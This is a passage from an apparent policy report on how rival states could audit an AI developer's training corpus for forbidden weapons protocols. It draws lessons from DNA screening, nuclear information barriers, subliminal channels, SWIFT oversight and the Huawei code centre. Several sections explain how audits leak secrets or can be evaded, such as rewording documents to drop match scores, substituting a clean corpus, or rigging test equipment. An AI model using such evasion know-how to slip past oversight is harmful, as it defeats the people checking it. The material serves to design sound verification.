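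The developer could return wrong numbers so that nothing matches. B can check for this by including some lines from popular web pages that almost any large corpus contains, since the developer can't tell these entries from the others. The developer could still leave the forbidden documents out of its own list, which is the binding problem again.

#### SecureDNA

A similar system already screens orders for synthetic DNA. Companies make DNA to a customer's design, and a dangerous customer might order parts of a virus. Customers treat their designs as trade secrets, while a public list of dangerous sequences would help people to evade the screening. The SecureDNA Foundation launched its free screening system in late 2022. In the design that Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, describe, an order goes through these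 steps:

1. The DNA company's software cuts the order into short overlapping pieces, some only 30 letters of genetic code long.
2. It scrambles each piece with a random number and sends the result to several key servers.
3. The key servers apply a secret key, of which each holds only a share. The software then removes its own scrambling and is left with a keyed hash.
4. The software sends the hash to a database that stores the hazard list only as keyed hashes.
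5. The database returns an approval, an alert or a refusal, with a signed record of how many pieces it checked and against which version of the list.

The key servers never see the order or the resulting hash, and the database can't read the order or the hazards. In one example, any three of five key servers can do the work, and they change their shares about every two weeks. A thief would have to break into three of them before the shares change again.

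The key servers also limit the number of hashes, which is essential because the pieces are short. DNA has four letters, so there are 4³⁰, or about 10¹⁸, possible pieces of 30 letters. If SecureDNA used ordinary hashes, a thousand computers each trying a billion pieces a second could try them all in about two weeks.

Baum and colleagues tested the system on more than 67 million letters of DNA that companies in the United States, Europe and China had made. It refused 0.41 percent of the genes, all of them closely related to a listed hazard. The system finds only exact matches, so its designers added many predicted variants of dangerous sequences to the list and removed pieces that also occur in harmless organisms. B could also add paraphrases of each protocol and remove phrases that are common in ordinary chemistry, though it could not list every rewording.

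The computing load would be manageable for A's corpus. Cutting 60 terabytes of text into non-overlapping 50-character pieces gives about 1.2 trillion pieces. The DNA company's software handles about 1,100 letters a second on one processor core. If each piece of text took as long as a letter of DNA, 1,000 cores would need about 13 days. B would cut its own list into overlapping pieces, as with a membership filter.

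SecureDNA's defence against guessing would be harder to apply here. Its key servers allow only as many hashes as DNA companies could plausibly need. An audit of A's corpus plausibly needs 1.2 trillion, so a dishonest developer could submit 1.2 trillion guesses in place of its documents. The custodian would first have to check every piece against the published Merkle root, and the developer must not see which pieces matched. Baum and colleagues also assume that the DNA company wants to avoid making anything dangerous, but B can't assume similar goodwill from A's developer, which may not want to be caught.

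Even a well-designed system can leak through an ordinary engineering fault. In *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025) found that the key servers and the database could not reliably identify which company was contacting them. An attacker who tricked an honest company into connecting to a corrupt server could impersonate that company and get around the limit on guesses. The researchers built a working demonstration of the attack without breaking any of the cryptography. Version 1.1.0 of the software includes their fix.

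When Sherman and colleagues reported the flaw, SecureDNA's team answered that keeping the hazard list secret was not very important, because public documents already describe most known hazards. The team also relies on monitoring to detect suspicious behaviour. Sherman and colleagues still consider secrecy an important goal, partly because an attacker who knew which variants were on the list could choose others. SecureDNA periodically replaces its variants for this reason, and B could do the same with its paraphrases before each audit. But B could not treat a leak as a minor problem, because one correct guess could expose a spy.

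### Refusals, delays and error messages

When a developer has the right to refuse questions, its refusals can disclose the secrets they are meant to protect. In OpenMined's method, the developer inspects each result before forwarding it. Suppose B asks whether a weapons laboratory supplied any text. If the developer forwards every "no" but withholds every "yes", B can read a refusal as a "yes".

More careful rules can fail in the same way. Suppose B asks for the largest number of documents that any one of the publishers P, Q and R supplied, and the answer is 9 million. B then asks the same about P and Q alone. If the answer is again 9 million, R's figure stays hidden. If it is smaller, R must have supplied 9 million. If the developer refuses to answer only when the answer would be smaller, B can infer R's figure from the refusal.

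The remedy is to base each refusal only on the question and the earlier answers, which B already knows. The developer then has to refuse the second question in both cases, because a smaller number was possible. B can predict the refusal and so learns nothing from it, but B sometimes loses an answer that would have done no harm. A's staff can't follow this rule convincingly, because they know what is in the corpus. The states would need to write the rule into the program that receives the questions, or exclude whole subjects, such as the identity of publishers, before the audit begins.

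The delay before each answer also reveals information. If a search stops at the first match, a quick answer suggests that the match came early in the corpus. Suppose B can distinguish 16 delays. Each delay could then reveal up to four bits beyond the two in the answer, so 40 questions could disclose up to 240 bits instead of 80. Rowstron suggests sending every answer after the same interval, for example 20 minutes, but did not build this into the prototype. Forty questions would then take more than 13 hours, which is tolerable for an audit between states.

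A fixed interval creates another problem when a search doesn't finish in time. B could write a question that takes too long only if a certain document is present. The program therefore has to return one of the agreed answers when time runs out, and that answer has to count towards the budget.

The same applies to errors. Rowstron's auditor reports them with a single word, but an ordinary error message would disclose much more. If a program reported that it could not open a file whose name contained a publisher and a year, B would learn about a licence without asking. Detailed messages should go into an encrypted log, and B should receive only the agreed word. The developer shouldn't see these messages while the search runs either, since an error on a particular document could show what B was looking for.

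### The price of each kind of answer

A and B can also limit leakage by choosing the form of the answer. Yes-or-no answers reveal the least. Counts reveal more, but the program can group them as "none", "one to nine" and "ten or more". A grouped count carries at most 1.6 bits of information and would hide the data mix almost completely, since any common kind of document would fall into the top group. Unlike noise, grouping doesn't make a single forbidden document harder to detect.

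Reporting exact scores can reveal confidential text and help the developer hide matches. Suppose the program reports how closely the best match in the corpus resembles one of B's passages, on a scale from 0 to 100. B can change the passage one word at a time, keep each change that raises the score, and approach the text of a document it has never seen. If the developer sees the scores, it can reword its documents until the scores fall. The states can prevent both by reporting only whether the score reaches a threshold fixed in advance, much as nuclear inspectors use information barriers. But B then doesn't learn about near misses. With a threshold of 80 percent of matching pieces, for instance, a protocol with 79 percent would be reported as clean.

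Excerpts disclose the most information. One of A's documents is about 6,000 bytes, or 48,000 bits, which is 600 times the budget for a whole session of 40 questions. Limiting how many documents inspectors may read would protect A, but it could cause them to miss violations. At the error rates of EleutherAI's search for RSV, only one in 4,500 flagged documents would be a real violation, so inspectors who read 100 of them at random would have about a 2 percent chance of seeing one.

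In the table, noise means differential privacy at ε = 1, and A learns the items in the third column only if its developer sees the results:

| Answer | What B learns | What A learns | Safeguard | Cost in detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | At most 1 bit per question | Whether anything in the corpus is on B's list | A budget of 40 questions | None until the budget runs out |
| Yes or no | At most 1 bit per question | Whether anything in the corpus is on B's list | Noise | B detects a single document at most 14% of the time, with 5% false alarms |
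| Count | Up to 33 bits, possibly including the data mix | How many documents match | Noise | B can distinguish zero only from about 8 documents, or 313 if 40 questions share the noise budget |
| Count | Up to 33 bits, possibly including the data mix | How many documents match | Three groups: none, 1–9, 10 or more | None, but B doesn't learn the full scale of a violation |
| Score from 0 to 100 | Up to 7 bits, and the wording of a document after many tries | How to reword documents to escape the search | Pass or fail at a fixed threshold | B misses everything just below the threshold |
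| Excerpt | Up to 48,000 bits per document | Which passage B was looking for | Inspectors may read at most 100 flagged documents | About a 2% chance of reading a real violation, unless better filtering comes first |

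## Arrangements that rival states have already accepted

Governments have agreed to several ways to answer a narrow question about something secret. American and Russian scientists designed a device to confirm that a container holds weapons plutonium without revealing the design of the weapon. Chemical inspectors can test a factory's samples without learning its recipes. European overseers read American searches of bank payments and can block them. Some of these arrangements never got past a demonstration, and the European Union and the United States are allies, so A and B can't simply copy one of them. But each arrangement had to satisfy governments, which no proposal for auditing a corpus has yet had to do.

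### Warheads behind an information barrier

Before a state dismantles a warhead under a treaty, inspectors want to confirm that it is real. They can't look inside because the design is highly classified (NTI). They can't read an ordinary radiation detector either, since its readings would reveal part of the design. Bundesstiftung Friedensforschung (2017), a German foundation for peace research, describes the usual solution, an *information barrier*. A machine takes the radiation measurement, processes it automatically, and shows the inspector only a green or red light.

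Under the Trilateral Initiative, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency planned a machine, AVNG, to check classified forms of plutonium without revealing classified information. Their experts had worked together since December 1997, according to *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*. One detector measures the energies of gamma rays, which depend on the mix of plutonium isotopes, and another counts neutrons arriving in bursts. A computer compares the results with agreed thresholds. *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers Design and Implementation* explains that the detectors and the computer making the comparison are entirely inside an information barrier, while the display, controls and power supply are outside. Anything that crosses the barrier has to pass through a filter that lets out only unclassified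 information.

Suppose the agreed minimum is 2 kilograms of plutonium. The light is green whether the container holds 2.1 kilograms or 6, so the inspector doesn't learn the exact mass. The fixed threshold suggested earlier for B's similarity scores works the same way.

Smith reports in *AVNG* that all three parties to the Trilateral Initiative took part in the machine's initial design. The United States then paid for the machine, and VNIIEF, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, built and demonstrated it. The political effort behind the initiative had ended by the time of a 2009 demonstration.

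Luke's *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design* describes how hard it is to satisfy both a host and a monitoring party when the two may be adversaries. The inspector must be able to trust the machine's indicator light, and the host must be able to trust that no other information gets out. These demands conflict because the inspector would like to take the machine apart after the measurement to check that it had not been rigged, but by then it has handled classified data and the host will not let anyone open it.

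The experts therefore required that inspectors be able to test the machine on unclassified material with known properties. B's planted documents would serve the same purpose. Both tests are weak in the same way, because a dishonest builder could include a hidden switch that makes the machine work correctly during tests and show green during the real measurement.

The UK-Norway Initiative brought together a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them. Its paper for a 2010 treaty conference notes that inspectors themselves have a duty not to acquire information that would help spread nuclear weapons (UK-Norway Initiative, 2010). An inspector who opened a matching document in A's corpus would be in a similar position, because it might teach the inspector and their government a dangerous procedure they did not already know.

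### A warhead test that never records the secret

AVNG checks whether an object has certain properties, or *attributes*, so a lump of weapons plutonium could pass without being a warhead. The alternative is to compare the object with a *template*, a warhead that the inspectors already accept as genuine. They might choose one at random from a deployed missile, since a state is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes.

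In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to make this comparison without recording the secret. *ZKPs* (2020), a survey of zero-knowledge methods, describes the version developed at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. A beam passes through each object and leaves an image on a detector behind it. Before the test, the host secretly loads the detector with the inverse of the image it expects, so the two images cancel out and leave an even grey.

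Suppose every spot on the detector should end up with 1,000 counts. The host preloads 700 counts where a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons through, and 400 where it lets 600 through. The inspector then sees about 1,000 everywhere, a number both sides knew in advance. If a fake lets 450 neutrons through at a spot preloaded with 700, the total is 1,150. Chance alone typically moves a count of 1,000 by about 32, so the inspector would notice. The host gives the preloaded counts the same kind of random variation, because otherwise the size of the variation would show how many counts came from the beam.

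A dishonest host could load a detector with the inverse image of the fake. To prevent this, the host hands over two sealed detectors, and the inspector decides at random which goes behind the template and which behind the other object. A detector prepared for the fake shows a pattern if it goes behind the template. If the host prepares both for the template, the one behind the fake shows a pattern. A cheating host therefore has at most a 50 percent chance of getting two grey images and passing a round. *ZKPs* describes this result less precisely, as a 50 percent probability that the objects are identical. The chance of passing ten rounds with fresh detectors is below one in 1,000.

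Later researchers replaced the preloaded image with other physical forms of encryption. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) simulated the comparison for a hollow sphere. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) used beam data from a five-minute measurement in its simulations. The host places a filter in the beam, and the detector responds to the combined thickness of the filter and the weapon's core, so a filter that is thick where the core is thin can hide the shape. The main security argument assumes that the signal depends only on this combined thickness.

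Comparing data doesn't require this physics, since matching hashes show that two corpora are identical. But B has no approved template to compare with A's corpus, so it has to search the corpus for forbidden attributes instead.

The comparison with warheads also fails because a corpus can be copied. If A gives up a warhead and inspectors follow the sealed container to the dismantling plant, A has one fewer warhead. If A's developer presents a clean corpus, it may still have the original, and sealing the inspected drives does not solve the binding problem.

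### Hidden messages in an honest signal

Even a device with a very simple output can send more than it appears to. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, worked on this problem in monitoring nuclear test bans. One state would place seismic sensors on another's territory and receive their readings. The monitoring state had to know that the host had not replaced the record of an explosion with ordinary tremors, and the host had to know that the sensors were not also sending out military secrets.

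A digital signature lets the host read the sensors' data but prevents it from signing a false reading. Encrypting everything would stop the host from telling what the sensors were sending, while the host could forge plain, unsigned readings.

Simmons then discovered that the signature itself can carry a hidden message, through what he called a *subliminal channel*. Many signature methods use a fresh random number each time, so the same reading has a huge number of valid signatures. A rigged sensor can try random numbers until the last ten bits of the signature match the ten bits it was built to leak, which takes about 1,000 attempts. The host sees a genuine reading with a valid signature and cannot tell that anything is wrong.

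Simmons traced the discovery to a plan for counting American missiles hidden among 1,000 silos. Sensors would confirm the number of missiles without revealing to the Soviet Union which silos held them. Ten hidden bits have 1,024 possible values, enough to identify a single silo.

ScienceBlogs (2018) reports that a reader familiar with Cold War missiles doubted this background story, though the mathematics does not depend on it. The main source is a chapter that Simmons wrote about 20 years later, partly from notes he no longer understood. The US National Security Agency accepted that the method worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent in practice.

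State A would face the same risk if a program or chip from B signed the audit's answers. Forty answers with ten hidden bits each would carry 400 bits, which is five times the 80-bit budget in the earlier example and enough for a 256-bit encryption key. A can prevent this by requiring a signature method that allows only one valid signature for each message, and by checking every signature before it leaves the building. The same rule should cover file sizes, sending times and any other part of the message that the program could vary.

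### Chemical inspectors who see only listed chemicals

Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention already use a form of blind analysis. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) may need to test a sample from a factory whose owner wants to protect trade secrets. They use an instrument that separates the chemicals in the sample, breaks up their molecules and records the fragments. The resulting pattern, a *mass spectrum*, can identify a chemical much as a fingerprint identifies a person.

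According to the OPCW, software called AMDIS separates the patterns of chemicals that leave the instrument at almost the same time. Inspectors identify compounds with the OPCW's own database. Normally they can also use large commercial libraries that cover many ordinary substances, but not in "restricted" mode. In that mode, they can still recognise a listed nerve agent, but they can't use those libraries to identify the factory's other ingredients.

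Under the procedure in OPCW (2024), technical specialists evaluate each spectrum considered for the OPCW's database and must reach a consensus. The Director-General then proposes the valid spectra to the Executive Council, a body of member states, which approves them. The database covered more than 5,000 chemicals, according to an OPCW presentation. The OPCW's scientific advisers wanted data on relevant chemicals not on the treaty's lists, since a search limited to listed substances can't identify a new one.

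A factory owner can check what the inspectors are looking for. *Handbook on Chemicals*, from India's treaty authority (NACWC), describes a published handbook of declared chemicals, and the OPCW has a fuller database on its website. Publishing the name of a nerve agent reveals little about how to make it. B can't publish its hazard list, so A can't check it in the same way.

A and B could adopt the approval procedure without the publicity. After the developer has committed to its corpus, cleared specialists from both states could read the proposed entries in a guarded room and reject any that fall outside the agreement. B could keep a few entries secret to protect its spies, but A would have good reason to cap that number and allow only a single yes-or-no answer for all of them.

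Chemistry also makes the search itself easier, because a molecule has a characteristic spectrum, while a developer can paraphrase or translate a protocol.

### Overseers who can block a search

The agreement on SWIFT data deals with B's questions rather than the measuring instrument. SWIFT, a Belgian company, carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury began ordering it to hand over messages so that analysts could trace terrorist funding. In 2010 SWIFT began storing part of the data only in Europe, so the Treasury needed an agreement with the European Union, which took effect that August.

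The European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022) explains how it works:

1. The Treasury requests certain types of messages from certain regions. Europol, the EU's police agency, checks that the request is as narrow as possible.
2. SWIFT gives the data to the Treasury, which keeps them in a system unconnected to any other database and deletes them after five years.
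3. An analyst who wants to search the data must first enter a reason to link the target to terrorism.
4. Overseers check the search and the reason, either immediately or afterwards. They can ask for more information or block the search, and the Treasury shares no results until they have finished.

At the time of the review, SWIFT employed three full-time overseers and the Commission had appointed one. Between December 2018 and November 2021, they checked all 29,807 searches, or about 40 every working day. They questioned 697 and blocked 114, about 0.4 percent of the total, because the search terms were too broad. That low rate of blocking could mean that the analysts were careful or that the overseers were lenient.

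The EU's review team examined a random sample of 20 searches and found no violations. By the sampling formula used earlier, a clean sample of 20 gives 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 14 percent of all searches, or some 4,100, broke the rules. The team also told the Treasury beforehand which searches it would examine, and the Treasury withheld some details because investigations were continuing. A and B could avoid part of this problem by fingerprinting the search log before drawing a sample.

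The reviews became more thorough. In the second review, in 2012, the European Commission made no checks based on log files. *Is the Commission’s report on Swift agreement biased?*, by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, questioned that review's largely favourable conclusions.

A more serious doubt arose in 2013, with allegations that the United States was accessing SWIFT's data outside the agreement. L24 quotes Cecilia Malmström, then the responsible EU commissioner, as welcoming the American government's assurances that it had not violated the agreement. Although the overseers could read every search in the official system, they could not have settled the matter, because a search made through a secret connection would not have appeared there. B's overseers would likewise not see an undeclared corpus.

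SWIFT is also a more reliable custodian than A's developer, because it keeps payment messages for its own business and has little reason to falsify them, while the developer may be hiding something. The overseers can judge a search only because they see its terms, so an overseer appointed by A to an audit of its corpus would see B's hazard list. An overseer working for the custodian could do the job, as long as neither state could force that person to reveal what they saw.

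Still, the agreement gives both sides a reason to continue. During the three years, European authorities received 47,845 leads from their own requests, and the overseers checked those searches too. Reciprocal audits could give A and B a similar reason, since a state that blocked fair questions could expect the other to do the same.

### Huawei's code and the software in use

In 2010 the Chinese company Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, England, where specialists could examine the source code of its telecommunications equipment. Huawei owned the centre, but the staff of about 40 needed the same security clearance as British intelligence officers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) chose which products the staff examined. The head of the NCSC chaired an oversight board, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair, and the accountants Ernst & Young checked every year that the centre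 could work independently of Huawei's headquarters.

According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019), the centre's staff evaluated 39 products in 2018 and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other faults. But the board could not be confident that the code they had read was the code running in British networks. The equipment runs a *binary*, which a build process produces from source code. The centre tried to rebuild four products from source and compare the results with Huawei's binaries.

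The attempt exposed serious disorder. Huawei's build machines contained leftover files from earlier work, some tools could produce different results from the same source, and components with the same version number differed significantly. Tom's Hardware's *UK Report* points out that Huawei could have supplied clean code for review and installed a version with a backdoor. The NCSC blamed poor engineering for the defects it found and did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them.

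This is the binding problem again, with software in place of a corpus, and an honest company can fail the test. If A's developer has changed or lost the programs it used to clean its documents, it may be unable to reproduce the text that entered the model, and B will not know whether the cause was carelessness or cheating. To avoid this, the developer would have to keep every cleaning program and its settings from the start, and show before training that the committed documents produce exactly the same tokens each time.

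The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) states that in 2020, ten years after the centre opened, Huawei supplied eight builds that the centre could match to Huawei's source code. The company promised the same for all official releases of network products sold in Britain from December 2020. The board still found no overall improvement during 2020 towards the quality the NCSC expected.

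Less technical problems also threatened the centre's work. Huawei's letter giving the director authority over money and staff expired in December 2020, and the replacement arrived late. Six of nine hardware deliveries were late, and a contract dispute limited the NCSC's choice of products. The board did not find that the late deliveries had harmed the work, but a developer could use such delays to obstruct an audit. A custodian's budget and legal powers should therefore not depend on documents that the developer has to renew.

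American trade sanctions on Huawei also covered the centre, so a third country's rules forced it to move into a separate company to keep operating. The NCSC concluded that tighter American rules would make some products harder to assess and advised network operators to stop buying them. Britain could respond this way because its operators were Huawei's customers. B is not a customer of A's developer, so the agreement has to set the penalty for a failed audit.

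### Oracle and TikTok

The United States chose a change of ownership for TikTok, the video app created by the Chinese company ByteDance. In January 2026 a new joint venture took over the app's American business. Mynavi News' *TikTok、米国事業の移管を完了 規制対応で統治枠組み再構築、CapCutなども対象* (2026) reports that the American software company Oracle and the investment firms Silver Lake and MGX each hold 15 percent, while ByteDance keeps 19.9 percent. Oracle stores American users' data in its cloud. The venture promises continuing audits of the app's source code and outside audits of its privacy and security programme.

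Oracle is thus a custodian that owns part of the business it protects. The US government, whose main concern is China's influence, may accept that, but Oracle would not be neutral between two states. If a company from B held A's corpus and also owned part of A's developer, it could profit from the data mix it was supposed to keep secret.

The venture has also promised to retrain TikTok's recommendation algorithm on American users' data and keep it in Oracle's cloud. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Mandated TikTok Transparency is Needed to Protect US Users*, consider this insufficient. ByteDance appears to have kept ownership of the underlying algorithm and licensed it to the venture on undisclosed terms, which might forbid certain changes. Retraining may also fail to remove a bias the algorithm acquired earlier. They want the venture to publish the licence terms and let independent researchers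 test what users see.

Their second objection applies directly to A's model. Retraining on an approved corpus might not undo earlier training on the forbidden protocols, so custody would have to begin with the model's random starting weights.

In August 2026 the White House lifted its ban on TikTok on government devices. China Money Network's *TikTok Ban Lifted on US Government Devices Amid Ownership Shift* (2026) reports that the memo lifting the ban cited the change of ownership, following a Justice Department opinion that the app no longer posed a national security threat. The stated reason was the change in control, not the findings of a code audit. A will not sell control of its developer to investors from B, so B would need an inspection strong enough to rely on without a change of ownership.

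## Who could serve as custodian between rival states

A and B can arrange such an inspection only if they agree on who runs it, or find a way to manage without anyone in that role. Almost any candidate will call itself neutral, so the two states need tests that it can visibly pass or fail:

1. It has no stake in the outcome. It would not gain money or power from a particular answer, or from what it sees in the corpus.
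2. No government can compel it to disclose anything. This includes the governments of its staff, of the company that runs its computers and of the country where they stand.
3. It can resist theft by intelligence services. Attackers with a state's resources have tried to break in, at its own invitation, and failed.
4. It is technically competent. Given a mock corpus of 10 billion documents, it finds the planted ones and reports hardly anything else.
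5. Both sides accept its hardware, because each has inspected it or supplied its own.
6. Only the two states together can remove it, and neither can starve it of money, visas or electricity.

Oracle would fail the first test because it owns part of TikTok's American business. Huawei's centre in Banbury would fail the last test because its director's authority depended on a letter from Huawei.

Theft is the hardest problem. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, cites a RAND study that found few institutions, if any, able to withstand sustained attacks by the world's most capable attackers. A custodian should therefore hold as little as possible for as short a time as possible. The tests matter most for whoever runs the search, because the search puts A's readable corpus and B's hazard list in the same place.

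### A data centre guarded by both sides

Harack and colleagues would run the search in a "neutral mutually verified data center". A third country or an international institution would control the site, while A and B would both inspect and guard it. In normal operation, nothing would enter or leave without the consent of both. For A's corpus, an audit might go as follows:

1. While the developer trains its model, equipment that B trusts produces commitments to the training data.
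2. A courier takes the encrypted corpus to the centre on three hard drives, and the key travels separately. B sends its hazard list the same way.
3. Software that both states have approved checks the corpus against the commitments, searches it and releases the agreed answer.
4. The centre wipes its computers.

The first step takes place in A, so neutral ground does not solve the binding problem. B still needs trustworthy equipment in the developer's own data centre.

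Each side would also have to check the neutral building and everything in it. Harack and colleagues expect intensive inspections at first, then further visits when someone replaces equipment, when one side demands an inspection, or at random. Between visits, cameras, radar, and sound and vibration sensors would watch for tampering. These monitors can also leak secrets. Someone who measures a chip's power use 1,000 times a second can sometimes extract data even from an enclave, so the monitors should report only aggregate figures. If every sensor signs its readings with its own key, an intruder has to defeat all of them at once.

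Software is easier to check than chips. Joint teams could write it, or the states could publish it and offer large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and nobody knows how to inspect them all without destroying the chip. Taking a few chips apart proves little about the rest, because nobody can show that two chips are identical. Inspectors can reliably image much older, single-layer chips, but these are far slower. A large number of them might manage a keyword search of A's corpus but could not run an AI auditor.

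If the developer disputes a match, people have to read the passage. Harack and colleagues would place assessors inside the centre and let them send out one bit per judgement, indicating whether the material complies. The signal could be as simple as a flag that both sides can see from far outside. Because assessors can't forget what they read, they might have to agree not to work for any state or major AI company for some years. In an extreme case they might live in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most situations. They also doubt that people can learn much from a huge dataset that their software would miss, so assessors are much better suited to reading single flagged passages.

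Both states might reserve the right to wipe or destroy every device with a memory if they feared an attack on the centre. A could abuse this right to stop an audit it was about to fail. But the developer would still have the original corpus and B would still have the commitments, so the agreement could require a new audit at A's expense.

A more ambitious version would move the training itself to a neutral site. The corpus would never leave the building for an audit, and B could watch the commitments being made. A would also lose the computers there if it abandoned the agreement, which would give it a reason to stay. That risk helps B, but it also makes A unlikely to put its best model and most expensive chips there.

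Harack and colleagues think construction of such centres could plausibly start immediately. They also acknowledge that the main security problems have no publicly known robust solution, and that letting both sides inspect the building makes those problems harder to solve. In their view, much of AI verification depends on whether the centre is feasible.

### Who checks B's questions?

A secure building does not protect A from a dishonest search list. Harack and colleagues give the example of a secret test that shows whether a military model recognises a certain camouflage pattern, and so reveals a weakness in the other side's army. A could insist that someone check B's list first, but B would then want to check the checker, and A would want to check that check. Harack and colleagues call this the "Who watches the watchers?" problem. They suggest several ways to limit it but do not claim to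 solve it.

Assessors from neutral countries could read B's list and confirm that every entry concerns a forbidden protocol. This is the most direct remedy, but it shows outsiders everything B wants to hide. Software could run the same check with less risk. If the program is public, B can study it and disguise an entry, though this takes effort and may make the entry less useful. Several countries could each write a private checker and compare the results. If only one checker flagged an entry, the states would investigate further.

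Another suggestion is to replace random parts of B's secret material with openly developed material that has the same declared purpose. If the answers change sharply, the secret part may serve a different purpose. This method suits a test with many questions of the same kind but works badly for A's corpus, where one secret entry might correctly find a protocol that every public entry misses. Replacing that entry would change the result sharply even if B had been honest.

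Having B commit to its list before A reveals its checking program offers better protection, because B then has to risk either failing the check or refusing a test that everyone can see is reasonable. Each checking program works only once, like a secret classifier. The agreement could also allow future checks of old lists, which would deter B from hiding something that better software might find in five years.

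### An international agency

An agency with many member states can most credibly claim to have no stake in the audit's result. The International Atomic Energy Agency and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons already send inspectors to sites that governments would rather keep private. A treaty could fix a new agency's budget for ten years, protect its archives from national courts and require the consent of both A and B to change its mandate. The agency's design could satisfy every test except technical competence and resistance to theft, which it would have to demonstrate.

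The weakness of an international agency is its staff, who are citizens of particular countries and will usually go home one day. Its member states also want to know what it is doing with their money and authority. Harack and colleagues describe the difficulty of making such an agency open enough for its members to trust but secure enough to carry out sensitive tasks, a problem the International Atomic Energy Agency has had for years.

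The agency could itself inspect A's developer, which the report calls direct verification, or rely on an intermediary. In one form of indirect verification, the agency checks only that A has written the agreed standard into its own law, and A's regulator inspects the companies, much as in civil aviation. In another, states send groups of experts to review each other, as members of the Financial Action Task Force do to combat money laundering. The audited side tends to prefer indirect checks because they keep outsiders away from its secrets. Such checks would be of little use to B, whose main fear is that A's government is helping the developer cheat.

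Harack and colleagues take no position on whether an international institution is desirable, but say one is particularly valuable when three or more states need complicated procedures. An institution saves twenty states from having to negotiate a separate custodian for every pair, but in an agreement between only two states it mostly adds people who might leak information.

### A neutral state

A neutral country can offer a site where neither A nor B controls the police, and betraying either would damage its reputation. Switzerland has public researchers who can build and search a large training corpus, as they did for the Apertus models. Singapore's AI Safety Institute took part in the enclave test of Google's Gemini. Harack and colleagues consider a neutral host one of the best overall options for a verification centre. They also suggest building several centres in different countries,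 so that no host can extract favours by threatening to close the only one.

But a building on Swiss soil is not necessarily beyond the reach of American or Chinese law. Both countries have laws that compel their companies to comply with government requests for data wherever the data are stored, according to Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* They examined 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, in 123 countries:

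| Nationality of the operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value |
|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% |

These are rough figures. Richardson and colleagues used reported investment as a stand-in for computing capacity, stopped collecting data in 2024 and probably undercounted Chinese operators, because public information about them is scarce. Even so, a data centre's location is clearly a poor guide to whose law applies to it. If China stored a corpus in Geneva with an American cloud company, the US government could order the company to hand it over.

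A legal claim does not always give a government control. Richardson and colleagues point out that this depends on the government's power to enforce the claim, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements. Encryption also helps protect the corpus, but someone has to decrypt it for the search, so A and B should exclude operators from both countries. They should also refuse any site whose owner they can't identify, which would rule out many existing data centres.

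The host's government is a further danger, because a Swiss court could order the centre to preserve data it had promised to destroy. A *digital embassy* is meant to prevent such interference by letting a country keep its data on computers in another country while retaining legal control over them. Estonia pioneered the idea and Monaco later adopted it, both through agreements with Luxembourg, so that essential government services could continue in an emergency.

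At a World Economic Forum session in January 2026, Swiss State Secretary Alexandre Fasel backed a global framework for such arrangements. Digital Watch's *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI* (2026) reports that he compared it to a "Vienna Convention for digital embassies". Under the original Vienna Convention, a host state may not enter an embassy or read its archives. Fasel said Switzerland could offer neutrality, stability and scientific expertise as a host. The Forum planned to launch a draft in April and then consult on it for a year.

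The proposal is meant to help the many countries that lack the energy and water for large data centres of their own, which is a different need from auditing. A digital embassy gives the country that owns the data total control over them. That would protect A's corpus from the Swiss government, but it would also let A keep B's inspectors out. For an audit, the host would have to grant immunity to a site that two rivals control jointly, which goes well beyond the agreements with Luxembourg.

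Governments may also be unwilling to send this kind of data abroad. Many have laws that require certain data to stay in the country. Cathy Li, who leads the Forum's work on AI, said at the session that countries often keep their data and model training at home and allow only finished models to be used across borders. An audit in Switzerland would require A to send its training data abroad.

Immunity also has a physical limit. Harack and colleagues note that a host can always seize a site by force, even if foreign guards defend it like an embassy. Switzerland has little reason to seize a site, but A and B could both put pressure on a small country that depends on them for trade. A neutral state therefore passes the test of removal only as long as it can resist that pressure.

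### A joint US–China body

The United States and China could appoint a joint body whose members have opposite interests and watch each other, instead of looking for a custodian with no stake in the result. Both countries have the necessary experts. American and Soviet teams worked together on verification methods during the Cold War, and Harack and colleagues suggest the same for AI. A joint body would also avoid sharing secrets with a third country. Neither government could dismiss it alone, though either could withdraw.

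Such a body would fail the first two tests by design, because its members would have a stake in the outcome and each government could order its half of the staff to report what they saw. This may be tolerable if the staff only guard the equipment and never read the data.

Deadlock is a greater danger, because Chinese members would be unlikely to vote that China had cheated, and American members would be just as reluctant to find an American company guilty. The two sides should therefore vote only before an audit, on matters such as the search program, the hardware and the number of questions. The program's answer should then go to both governments without another vote.

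### A company or a non-profit

Private organisations could start soonest, partly because a contract is much quicker to negotiate than a treaty. OpenMined and AVERI have already taken part in tests in which the models or questions were kept secret, and the large cloud companies know more about running data centres than any international agency does.

A company from A or B fails the test of compulsion for the reason Richardson and colleagues give. A company from a third country still has to obey that country's courts. Most companies with the necessary skills also sell chips, cloud services or AI models, so they could profit from knowing A's data mix. A non-profit avoids some of these conflicts, but it depends on donors and is unlikely to withstand a determined intelligence service.

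Private organisations are better suited to work that involves no secrets. They could write the search software in public, build mock corpora and run competitions for finding flaws. If one of them turned out to be working for B, A's engineers could still find any flaw it had planted in the published code, and the organisation would never have had the real corpus.

### Doing without a custodian

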